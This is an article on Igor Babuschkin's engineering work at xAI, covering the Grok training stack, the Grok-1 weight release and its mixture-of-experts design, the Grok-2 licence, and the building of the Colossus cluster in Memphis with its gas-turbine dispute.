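# Igor Babuschkin's engineering work on Grok and the Colossus supercomputer

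## xAI's start and the software behind the first Grok models, 2023 to early 2024

Igor Babuschkin is an AI engineer and former physicist who founded xAI in 2023 with Elon Musk and ten others, and led much of its engineering until he left on 13 August 2025. xAI makes Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. It trained later versions on Colossus, a computing cluster it built in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Much of the evidence for Babuschkin's share in this work is his own account, in a farewell post he published on X on his last day.

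Babuschkin studied physics and worked briefly at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, drew him into machine learning. He joined DeepMind and became a technical lead on AlphaStar, a system that learned the video game StarCraft II partly by playing against itself. He then spent nearly two years on OpenAI's technical staff, according to *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023), and his projects included the language model GPT-3.5.

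In his farewell post, Babuschkin wrote that he and Musk talked for hours when they first met, and that he started xAI because both felt the need for a new AI company with "a different kind of mission". SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) quotes his account of that mission, in which founders who took Musk's warnings about powerful AI seriously would build AI that benefits humanity. At the company's launch event in July 2023, he had given a more scientific aim, saying he wanted to use the new technology to make progress in understanding the universe.

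Musk "personally recruited" Babuschkin, according to Musk's biographer (Isaacson, 2023, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*). In April 2023, Musk gave Babuschkin and his team three goals: a bot that could complete programmers' code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT series, and, much further off, a general intelligence that could reason and pursue truth. Musk also told Isaacson that he would run xAI himself. The team xAI listed on its public website that July consisted of 12 men, including Musk and Babuschkin (Fortune, 2023).

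### What Babuschkin did, and who confirms it

Babuschkin wrote in his farewell post that early on he built many of the tools xAI used to launch and manage training jobs. He later oversaw much of the company's engineering, across infrastructure, product and applied AI.

Outside sources support the second claim better than the first. Beltran's November 2023 chart lists him only as a member of technical staff. By February 2025 reporters were using more senior titles. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) also called him the "engineering chief", and The Independent called him "head of engineering". Both were covering his public explanation of a change to Grok's instructions, so by then he was answering for the product as well as the systems it ran on. When he left, *Co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI departs the company* (Zeff, 2025) reported that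 he had led engineering teams. Musk's public reply, "We wouldn't be here without you", was warm but unspecific. None of these accounts credits him with the launch tools.

Other founders also had a claim to this work. Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, reported that a slide deck for xAI's investors listed Kyle Kosic, who came from OpenAI, as a reliability engineer working on automation, scalability and distributed computing. That description closely matches the software in question. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, went further, writing that Kosic "oversaw infrastructure". Kosic left in April 2024, which fits Babuschkin's "later" if Babuschkin took over some of those duties, though no source describes a handover. Manuel Kroiss had worked with Babuschkin on the engineering of AlphaStar, and Ross Nordeen had experience scaling large GPU clusters. The safest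 reading is that Babuschkin wrote a good part of the early tooling, within a small group who could all have written some of it.

### Why one failed chip stops a training run

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Companies set these numbers by training the model on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. In a training run, thousands of synchronised GPUs work on one model for weeks or months.

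In each step of the run, every group of GPUs predicts the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a different batch of text, measures the errors and calculates how each weight should change to reduce them. The groups then exchange these corrections over the network, average them and apply the same update. No group can start the next step until the others have sent their corrections.

Large models add a second dependency, because they do not fit on one chip. xAI's first prototype had 33 billion parameters. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the weight and the other values that training tracks for it, or about 528 gigabytes for a model this size. A leading GPU of 2023 had 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model during training would therefore take at least seven GPUs, and if one failed, the part of the model stored on it would be lost.

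xAI's *Announcing Grok*, published on 3 November 2023, compared a training run to a freight train that leaves the tracks if a single car derails. It listed the causes of failure xAI had to deal with: manufacturing defects, loose connections, wrong configuration, degraded memory chips and the occasional random bit flip, where a stored 0 becomes a 1 or vice versa. A bit flip can be worse than a crash because the GPU may keep running and send a wrong number to all the others.

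If each GPU fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours (an illustrative assumption, not xAI's figure), and failures are independent, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs will have one failure about every 4.4 hours. A cluster of 100,000 will have one about every 26 minutes. A two-month run on the smaller cluster would have more than 300 failures, and the chance of no failures on a given day would be below half a percent.

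xAI was not alone in seeing the problem this way. "At scale, failure is the default" is a line from Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, a talk on lessons from training the AuroraGPT models. Their answer was to allow recovery at three levels: the whole job, the single machine (a "node") and the single process.

### The training stack of November 2023

A training stack is the software that starts a training run, spreads it over many machines, monitors it and restarts it. xAI wrote that it had built its own from three existing technologies. It did not publish what it used each one for, but each has a typical use.

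- **Kubernetes** is an open-source system for running programs across a cluster. An engineer declares what should be running, and Kubernetes assigns the programs to machines and starts replacements when they die.
- **Rust** is a programming language for fast, low-level software. Its compiler refuses to build programs that contain certain common errors, such as using memory after releasing it, or letting two threads change the same data at once without coordination.
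- **JAX** is a Google library for numerical computing in Python. A researcher writes the model as mathematical functions, and JAX derives the corrections to the weights, compiles the calculation for the GPUs and splits it among them.

xAI's enthusiasm was mostly for Rust, which it said "prevents the majority of bugs one would typically find in a distributed system". That is generous. Rust's compiler catches mistakes inside one program, while many of the worst faults in a distributed system arise between machines, when one waits for a message that another never sent. The argument from staffing is more convincing. A small team that spends its days repairing infrastructure has no time left for research, and xAI wanted code that would run for months with little supervision. Even in June 2024 the company had only about 100 employees, by an outside estimate that Mathews cited.

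xAI said its custom systems immediately identified every type of hardware failure and handled it automatically. It gave no failure counts or recovery times, and the passage ended by inviting readers to apply for a job, so "every type" and "immediately" are best read as goals.

Any recovery of this kind depends on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and of whatever else the run needs to resume, such as its place in the training data. After a failure the machines load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Saving often wastes time on writing, and saving rarely wastes it on repetition. If writing a checkpoint takes $C$ minutes, failures come every $M$ minutes on average, a restart takes $R$ minutes and the run saves every $T$ minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

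$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

The middle term is there because a failure falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2CM}$. If saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten, again as an illustration, the cluster of 10,000 GPUs should save about every 23 minutes, and it loses some 12% of its time. With 100,000 GPUs, the best interval falls to about 7 minutes and the loss rises to around two-thirds. The formula is crude when failures are that frequent, but it is right that the loss rises with cluster size, so software that is adequate at one scale can be useless at ten times that scale.

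xAI also reported that it kept "a high Model Flop Utilization" on unreliable hardware. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind that training consists of. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the arithmetic that the model strictly requires per second, divided by the most that the chips could do in theory. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second, push two million tokens a second through a 33-billion-parameter model, the required work is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second against a peak of $10^{18}$, and MFU is 40%. Chips that sit waiting for data or for each other pull the figure down.

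xAI gave no number for "high", so the claim is impossible to check. For comparison, Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, in a run that apparently took about 510 hours on 8,192 GPUs. About a tenth of that time was overhead, including 14 hours of restarting and 6.5 hours of repeating lost work. xAI has published no such figures for Grok-1. The size of the Grok-1 run is also unclear, because the company wrote of synchronising "tens of thousands of GPUs for months on end" but a few lines later said its next jump would require runs on tens of thousands of accelerators.

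In a 2026 internal memo quoted in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low." That May, Musk announced a replacement software stack, written in C, for training Grok 5 and predicted that it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on large runs, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026). Both remarks came months after Babuschkin had left and concern far larger clusters, so they are weak evidence of how well xAI's software worked in 2023. They do suggest that its efficiency at the original scale did not carry over automatically to larger clusters.

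### From Grok-0 to Grok-1.5

After its July 2023 launch, xAI first used the stack to train Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters. By xAI's account, Grok-0 came close to Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with half the training resources. xAI said it then developed Grok-1 over the four months before the November announcement, and called it the best it could do with two months of training. When it released the model's weights in March 2024, xAI said the main phase of training had ended in October 2023.

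xAI reported the scores below itself, and they are now only of historical interest. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, HumanEval tests the ability to write short Python programs, GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and MATH has harder problems, up to competition level. xAI announced Grok-1.5, the successor to Grok-1, in March 2024.

| Test | Grok-0 | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | Grok-1.5 | GPT-4 |
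|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 39.7% | 48.1% | 63.2% | 74.1% | 67% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 90% | 92% |
| MATH | 15.7% | 23.5% | 23.9% | 50.6% | 42.5% (2023 table), 52.9% (2024 table) |

xAI wrote that Grok-1 surpassed every other model in its compute class, meaning models trained with a similar amount of computation, and named GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1. In coding the lead was wide. On MATH it was less than half a point over GPT-3.5, and on GSM8K Grok-1 and Inflection-1 had the same score. The company conceded that models trained with much more data and computation, such as GPT-4, were better, and its figures put GPT-4 ahead on all four tests. Reporters accepted this placing. Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* credits the company with "a healthy pace of development".

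Questions from published tests circulate on the web, so a model may have seen them in training. xAI acknowledged this and, as a check, tested the models on the 2023 Hungarian national high school final in mathematics, which was published at the end of May, after xAI had collected its training data. xAI staff marked the answers by hand. GPT-4 scored 68%, Grok-1 59% (a C), Anthropic's Claude 2 55%, GPT-3.5 41% and Grok-0 37%. xAI used the same prompt for every model and said it had not tuned for the exam. The four-point gap between Grok-1 and Claude 2 means little, because xAI used only one exam and marked it itself. The 22-point gap between Grok-0 and Grok-1 is better evidence that the improvement was real and not an effect of leaked questions.

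Grok-1.5 came two weeks after xAI released Grok-1's weights. It could take in 128,000 tokens at once, 16 times as many as Grok-1, and its MATH score was more than double Grok-1's. It scored higher than GPT-4 in coding, though xAI was using a year-old version of GPT-4 for the comparison. Anthropic's new Claude 3 Opus was ahead on all four tests.

xAI still used JAX, Rust and Kubernetes as the foundation, but it now gave more detail about how it handled hardware failures. A custom orchestrator, the program that supervises the run, automatically detected problematic nodes and removed them from the job. The team had also sped up checkpointing, which lowers $C$ in the formula above, and data loading and restarts, which lower $R$. In the illustration with 100,000 GPUs, cutting a restart from ten minutes to two would recover about 30% of the running time. The company also said that the framework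 let researchers try new model designs at scale with little effort. It again gave no figures for uptime or utilisation, did not name the engineers, and ended by inviting others to apply.

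## The release of Grok-1's weights, March 2024

On 17 March 2024, xAI published the weights of Grok-1 for anyone to download. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the release as the raw base model from the end of the main phase of training, in October 2023. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. The chatbot that paying subscribers used on X had been trained further for conversation, and xAI did not release that version's weights.

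xAI released the weights with the architecture, which is the design of the network that uses them, and a short JAX program for loading the model and generating text. It put both code and weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell them as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices. It did not publish the training code or the training data, which it described only as "a large amount of text data".

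The release therefore reveals little about Babuschkin's engineering, because the launch tools he said he built belonged to the training stack, which stayed private.

### How Grok-1's mixture of experts works

Grok-1 has 314 billion weights but uses only about a quarter of them on any one token. Each token passes through 64 layers as a list of 6,144 numbers, which each layer updates in two stages. The first stage, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each token's list separately.

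An ordinary ("dense") model sends every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture of experts has several in parallel, called experts, and Grok-1 has eight in each layer. For a token with the list $x$, the second stage works like this:

1. A small network called the router calculates a score for each of the eight experts from $x$.
2. The two experts with the highest scores, $a$ and $b$, each process $x$. The other six do nothing.
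3. The layer adds the two results, with weightings $w_a$ and $w_b$ that depend on the scores:

$$y = w_a E_a(x) + w_b E_b(x)$$

The next layer has its own router and eight experts, so it may send the same token to a different pair. The router and experts learn how to divide tokens during training, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts, and the division need not match any category a person would recognise.

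The share of active weights is slightly more than a quarter, because every token uses all of the attention weights. xAI's published dimensions imply about 5.6 billion of those, if the attention stage has the usual layout. The table that converts between 131,072 possible tokens and lists of numbers adds 0.8 billion. That leaves about 307.6 billion weights in the experts, and the number in use for each token is

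$$6.4 + \frac{2}{8} \times 307.6 \approx 83 \text{ billion}$$

Published estimates fall on both sides of this figure. *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives 79 billion, which is simply a quarter of the total, and noze's *Grok-1* gives 86 billion.

Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight used, or about 167 billion for Grok-1. A dense model of the same size would need 628 billion. Grok-1's computation per token is much closer to that of Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, although Grok-1 is about 4.5 times as large.

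### Why it still needs about eight GPUs

The design saves much less memory than computation. The router picks a new pair of experts for every token in every layer, and nobody knows the choice in advance, so all eight experts have to be kept in memory. If the choices were random and evenly spread, the chance that a given expert would go unused over 20 tokens would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

The alternative would be to keep the experts in slower storage and fetch them when needed. Two experts in each of 64 layers come to about 77 GB at one byte per weight. Fetching them over a 50 GB-per-second connection would take about a second and a half per token.

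xAI published the weights in a compressed form that takes one byte each, half of the usual two. indigoskyai's *Grok-1*, a copy of xAI's instructions, calls the download an "int8 checkpoint", meaning that it stores weights as whole numbers between −128 and 127, along with scaling factors to convert them back. At one byte each, 314 billion weights take 314 GB. The actual download was 318.24 GB, as the programmer Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted. The extra 4 GB probably consists of scaling factors and a few parts that xAI stored more precisely.

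Willison estimated that running the model would take about 320 GB of GPU memory, the nominal capacity of four 80 GB GPUs. Four GPUs would leave little room for the attention stage's record of the text so far, which takes about 2 GB at Grok-1's limit of 8,192 tokens, or for the working space the calculations need. Asif and colleagues put the requirement at eight 80 GB GPUs, a common number for a single server.

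xAI's example code was also slow. The company warned that its implementation of the expert layers was "not efficient". It had avoided custom kernels, which are small programs written to make a GPU do one calculation fast, because it wanted a simple way to check that the model worked correctly.

### The Vector Institute's test

Asif and colleagues, engineers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, tested Grok-1 soon after its release. The code was so slow that they used only three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They compared Grok-1 with four other models whose weights were public, and gave each model five worked examples before each question.

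| Model | Parameters | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25.0% | – |
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33.0% | – |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.56% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46.0% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.63% | 41% | 44% |

The engineers called Grok-1's results "underwhelming" for a model that needs so much hardware, and concluded that it fell short of the best open models. The first judgement is sound, but the data don't establish the second. The three subjects have 270, 100 and 100 questions, and guessing would score 25%. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, answered about 201 of the 470 questions correctly, Grok-1 192 and Llama 2 184. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance. The test does show that Grok-1 had no clear advantage over Mixtral,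 which is about a seventh of its size. The results don't contradict xAI's own, higher score on the full test, which covers many more subjects.

The engineers also had the models continue prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, Mixtral 0.378, GPT-3.5 0.255 and GPT-4 0.222. The engineers suggested that Grok-1's level might be intentional, since xAI had advertised a chatbot with a "rebellious streak". A simpler explanation, which they gave as a caveat, is that Grok-1 was a base model without the later training that often reduces toxicity.

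### Why March 2024, and who did the work

xAI's announcement gave no reason for the release, but its timing suggests one. At the end of February, Musk had sued OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He alleged that it had broken a "Founding Agreement" to make its most advanced AI open source and to operate as a non-profit. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed and published emails to show that Musk had known of its plans to keep its technology proprietary and had agreed to them.

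Critics pointed out that Musk's own company had not opened its technology either. On 11 March, in a post quoted by Interactive Brokers, Musk said that xAI would open source Grok that week. The Linux news site It's FOSS thought he had taken the criticism seriously. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) likewise suggested that the move could be a reaction to his lawsuit against OpenAI. AI News' *Elon Musk xAI open sources Grok* (2024) described it more generously, as an effort to speed up the development and adoption of AI.

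The evidence that the lawsuit motivated the release is circumstantial, though the lawsuit explains the week of the release well. xAI also had little to lose by releasing the weights, because it was about to replace the model with Grok-1.5.

Little evidence connects Babuschkin to the release. Mashable reported, in an article reposted on cur.at, that the account that uploaded Grok-1 to the code-sharing site GitHub apparently belonged to him. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, came from another account, szymonxai, according to the upload history of xAI's *grok-1*. The uploads don't show who decided on the release, prepared the weights or wrote the example code, and xAI named no engineers in its announcement, so the release is best credited to the company.

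### How useful the release was

Grok-1's licence let outside engineers adapt the model without asking xAI, and they soon did. In *Add grok-1 support*, arki05 (2024) contributed code for Grok-1 to llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and a maintainer approved it five days after the release. On 25 March, HPC-AI Tech's *314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x* (2024) offered a version for PyTorch, a framework that more AI researchers use than JAX. The speed-up in the title is the company's own figure. The chipmaker AMD (2024) then made its own compressed version, and its instructions listed HPC-AI Tech's conversion as a possible starting point.

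The weights also let people study the internal behavior of a very large mixture-of-experts model. In *Running experiment*, the Hugging Face user rmems reported that the experts in Grok-1's first layer could be reduced to three possible values per weight without changing which experts the router chose. Experiments like this require access to the weights, not just to a chatbot.

For most other purposes Grok-1 was a poor choice. Anyone who wanted a working chatbot had to train the base model further. Ordinary training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so adjusting all of Grok-1's weights would require about 5,000 GB, or at least 63 GPUs with 80 GB each. Methods that train a small set of added weights would need fewer GPUs, but Mixtral gave similar results on Vector's questions and was a fraction of the size. The Decoder also pointed out that xAI supplied no ethical or safety guidelines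 with the model, which had probably received little or no safety training.

The missing data and training code also limited research. Without the data, outsiders could not check whether test questions had leaked into it or trace a bad answer to its source. Without the code, they could not repeat the training run or learn how xAI had kept it going through hardware failures. "Open weights" is therefore more accurate than "open source", the term that Musk and much of the press used.

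By October 2025, the grok-1 repository on xAI's GitHub page had about 50,500 stars (bookmarks) and 8,400 forks (copies). Both take only a click, so they measure attention better than use. The release was probably most valuable to engineers who wanted a large mixture-of-experts model to practise on.

### Grok-2 and the promise of Grok 3

xAI did not publish another Grok model's weights until 23 August 2025, ten days after Babuschkin left. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes Musk's description of it as "our best model last year". Musk called it Grok 2.5, while the files carry the name Grok 2. This time xAI released the tuned model and withheld the base model, and it wrote its own licence.

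| | Grok-1, March 2024 | Grok-2, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Base model | Tuned for conversation |
| Parameters | 314 billion | 270 billion |
| Download | 318 GB | About 500 GB |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI's community licence |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Only within xAI's acceptable use policy |
| Use in training other AI models | Allowed | Forbidden, except for modified versions of Grok-2 |
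| Can xAI revoke the licence? | No | Yes |
| Training data and code | Withheld | Withheld |

Grok-2 is a smaller model than Grok-1 but a larger download because xAI stored it at about two bytes per weight. Unsloth's *Grok 2* gives its full size as 539 GB, which matches 270 billion weights at two bytes each. xAI's *Grok 2* gives instructions for compressing the weights to one byte each for use and splitting them across eight GPUs. Each GPU then holds about 34 GB of weights, which is consistent with xAI's requirement of more than 40 GB of memory per GPU.

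The AI engineer Tim Kellogg objected to the licence's "anti-competitive terms". In the November 2025 version, xAI (2025) bars users from training other general-purpose models on Grok-2's outputs, but a later clause places no restrictions on their use. Users also lose the licence if they join a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a suit against them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) found no training data, training code or paper, and noted that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not recognise the licence.

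Musk also promised in August 2025 to open source Grok 3 in about six months. When asked on X in February 2026 whether he still would, he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). A year after the promise, Reddit users pointed out that xAI had still not released the model, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*.

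xAI did publish other software in 2026. In January it released the code that recommends posts on X. In July it released its coding tool, Grok Build, under Apache 2.0 to regain trust, after users discovered that the tool had been uploading their files to xAI's cloud storage, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. Neither release included the weights of a Grok language model. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that xAI had published Grok 3's weights, and Grok-2 was still the newest Grok model that outsiders could download and run.

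## Building Colossus in Memphis, 2024 to 2025

xAI built Colossus because it could not run enough GPUs to train a much larger model than Grok-2. Musk, Babuschkin and two other co-founders, Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, told the story in February 2025, in the livestream that launched Grok 3. xAI had trained Grok-2 on just 8,000 GPUs, according to Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*. Business Today reported that power and cooling trouble cut this to the equivalent of about 6,500. Its article dramatises the event, so the dialogue is unreliable, but the number fits the 80% efficiency it also mentions. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, had given a higher figure, about 15,000. xAI may have had more GPUs than it could keep running on one job, though neither article explains the difference.

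xAI received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data centre. According to the fan site TeslaMagz, the decision to build came in April 2024 and the team had four months.

### Converting the factory

xAI saved much of that time by taking over an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Lockwood, who keeps detailed public notes on supercomputers, describes four halls, each with 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that makes 12,500 servers. Dell supplied about half of the racks and Supermicro the rest.

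A Supermicro rack holds 64 GPUs. Liquid carries heat away from metal plates on the chips, and a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door captures much of the rest. To start quickly, xAI rented about a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. The city's utility expected the site to use up to a million gallons of water a day and 150 megawatts of power, according to Hetzner.

Power was the harder problem. The 100,000 GPUs needed 150 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment. Lockwood puts the site's supply in July 2024 at 8 megawatts, enough for about 5,300 GPUs. Buntz gives 15 megawatts, enough for 10,000. Gas generators on the site had to make up most of the difference.

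Power demand can also fall and rise sharply within seconds during training, because the GPUs all compute at the same time and then all wait for the network. xAI used Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, to absorb these swings.

xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, and its power draw rose to about 250 megawatts. Buntz describes all of the GPUs as H100s, but Musk had said in September 2024 that 50,000 would be H200s, a version with more memory.

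### How RDMA works, and what NVIDIA claims

The GPUs in a training run have to exchange corrections to the model's weights at every step. In an ordinary network transfer, the processors at both ends spend time copying the data and managing its journey. Colossus uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), by which one machine reads or writes another's memory without going through its processor. A typical transfer between GPUs has four steps:

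1. Before the run, each server registers parts of its memory with its network cards, and gives the other servers the addresses and an access key.
2. To send data, a program places a short order in a card's queue, saying where the data is and which remote address it should go to.
3. The card reads the data directly from the GPU's memory and sends it over the network.
4. The receiving card checks the key and writes the data directly into the other GPU's memory.

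Each GPU in Colossus has its own network card that runs at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. Suppose every GPU has 10 gigabytes of corrections to average with the others. With a common method, each GPU sends about twice that much, which takes 0.4 seconds at full speed. If the calculation takes 2 seconds and the exchange starts only after it finishes, the whole step takes 2.4 seconds.

The network itself is Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet, the standard technology for wired networks. Its maker, NVIDIA (2024), said that it maintained 95% data throughput while training Grok, and that standard Ethernet delivers only 60% at such a scale. NVIDIA blamed the difference on flow collisions. A large network has many equally good routes between two servers, and a standard switch usually assigns each stream of data to a route without checking how busy it is. Two heavy streams can therefore share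 one link while another stands empty. If eight streams choose at random among eight links, the share of links that carry any traffic is, on average,

$$1 - \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^8 \approx 66\%$$

This simple model comes close to NVIDIA's 60%. Spectrum-X avoids the problem by spreading the packets of a single stream over several links, based on how busy each link is. The packets may arrive out of order, but the receiving card can still write each one to its proper place in memory. The system also signals senders to slow down before queues overflow.

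Raising throughput from 60% to 95% speeds up training by a smaller proportion. In the example, the exchange would take 0.67 seconds at 60% and 0.42 seconds at 95%, so the whole step would take about 10% longer on the slower network. The gap shrinks if GPUs send some corrections while still calculating others, as they often do. NVIDIA was promoting its own product, and it did not describe the test or say how it had set up the standard network. A well-tuned standard network might do better than 60%.

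### The wrong BIOS setting

In his farewell post, Babuschkin described a fault that appeared as xAI approached its deadline. The machines were having unexplained trouble communicating over RDMA. He wrote that "our infra team" flew to Memphis, arrived in the middle of the night and began searching through the output of the lspci command. The cause was a wrong BIOS setting.

The lspci command lists the devices attached to a Linux computer's PCI Express connections, which link its processor, GPUs and network cards. Its detailed output also shows each connection's speed and options. A Colossus server has eight GPUs and nine network cards, so the whole cluster has more than 200,000 of these devices. That is too much output to read in full, but an engineer can compare the output from a healthy server and a faulty one and look for lines that differ.

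The BIOS is built-in software that starts a computer and configures its hardware before the operating system loads. Some of its settings control how devices exchange data over PCI Express. Babuschkin did not name the setting that was wrong, but one plausible candidate is Access Control Services, a security feature that can force data moving between a GPU and a network card to pass through the processor. That defeats much of the purpose of RDMA. The lspci command shows whether the feature is on.

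A fault like this can slow the entire cluster even if it affects only one server. If the detour cut a single GPU's connection to a fifth of its normal speed, its exchange would take 2 seconds instead of 0.4. Every other GPU would have to wait, so each step would take 4 seconds instead of 2.4. The source would also be hard to find because all the machines would seem slow.

Musk had told a similar story six months earlier, at the Grok 3 launch. *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3* (Buntz, 2025) reports that he recalled debugging a BIOS mismatch at 4:20 a.m., and it also lists mismatched BIOS firmware among the team's problems. Musk and Babuschkin were both insiders, so this is not independent confirmation, but Musk's earlier account makes it unlikely that Babuschkin embellished the basic facts for his farewell.

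### What the 122 days measured

The 4:20 a.m. in Musk's story matches a post of 22 July 2024, in which he congratulated the teams on starting training in Memphis at "~4:20am local time" (Tom's Hardware, 2024). But he did not announce the 122 days until 2 September, when he wrote that xAI had brought the cluster of 100,000 GPUs online "this weekend" and that the work had taken that long "from start to finish".

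The shorter count of 19 days is easier to date. NVIDIA measured it from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Musk used the same figure when the cluster went live in July, according to The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?*, so the first rack probably arrived around 3 July.

Neither Musk nor NVIDIA gave a starting date for the 122 days. The table works backwards from the two possible endings.

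| Event in 2024 | Day, if the count ended on 22 July | Day, if it ended on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | 0 (22 March) | 0 (2 May) |
| Public announcement of the Memphis site, 5 June | 75 | 34 |
| First rack arrives, about 3 July | 103 | 62 |
| Training starts, 22 July | 122 | 81 |
| Musk says all 100,000 GPUs are online, about 1 September | 163 | 122 |

The September ending is more likely, because it is the plain meaning of Musk's post and a start in early May fits a decision in April. The timing of the doubling also supports this. If the 92 days had started on 22 July, they would have ended on 22 October, but NVIDIA wrote on 28 October that the doubling was still in progress. A start on 1 September gives an end date of 2 December, which is consistent with NVIDIA's statement.

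Babuschkin's account fits July better, because it places the BIOS fault close to the deadline. He may have meant the deadline for starting the first training run, with the rest of the GPUs to follow. Some accounts also date the choice of Memphis to March. Hetzner dates it to June, when the public learned of the project, but that is a month after even the later starting point.

In either case, the cluster was probably far from complete on 22 July. Musk wrote that day of 100,000 GPUs "on a single RDMA fabric", but Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear how many were online. The small grid supply is another reason to doubt that the cluster was complete.

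Completing a cluster of this size in 122 days is still remarkably fast, but that time does not include constructing the building. Comparing it with the 18 to 24 months quoted for a new data centre therefore overstates how much faster xAI worked.

### Who built it

Press reports have credited Babuschkin with leading the construction of Colossus. He claims less in his own account, which describes a team solving a communication fault. That work is part of getting a finished machine to train a model. No source describes him as being in charge of the building, its power supply or its cooling.

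Other people and companies have better-documented roles than Babuschkin in building Colossus. Nvidia said it had built the facility and the supercomputer jointly with xAI. Musk's July post thanked the teams at xAI, X and Nvidia, and "supporting companies", which would include Dell and Supermicro. At xAI, Brent Mayo was the senior official responsible for building infrastructure. Kyle Kosic, whom Nolan credits with overseeing infrastructure, may have helped plan the cluster, but he left in April 2024, before the first rack arrived.

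Babuschkin may have had a larger role, since he later oversaw infrastructure, though he did not say when that oversight began. He helped present the cluster at the Grok 3 launch, where he called it "the biggest, fully connected H100 cluster of its kind", according to Buntz. The evidence supports crediting him with a leading part in making the cluster work for training, and xAI and its suppliers with building it.

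### The dispute over gas turbines

The gas turbines that let xAI start quickly in Memphis also led to a dispute that is still in court. xAI ran them without air permits. The county health department held that it regulates such turbines only if they stay in one place for more than 364 days. In April 2025, aerial images showed 35 turbines at the site, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the turbines, estimated that they emitted between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help form smog, and Memphis already had poor air.

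The legal fight then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed more turbines to power Colossus 2, its second data centre in the area. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The NAACP says there were at least 27 turbines, able to generate 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

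xAI replied that it had relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator. In July 2025 the regulator had told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. xAI also argued that the law allowing private groups to bring such cases was unconstitutional.

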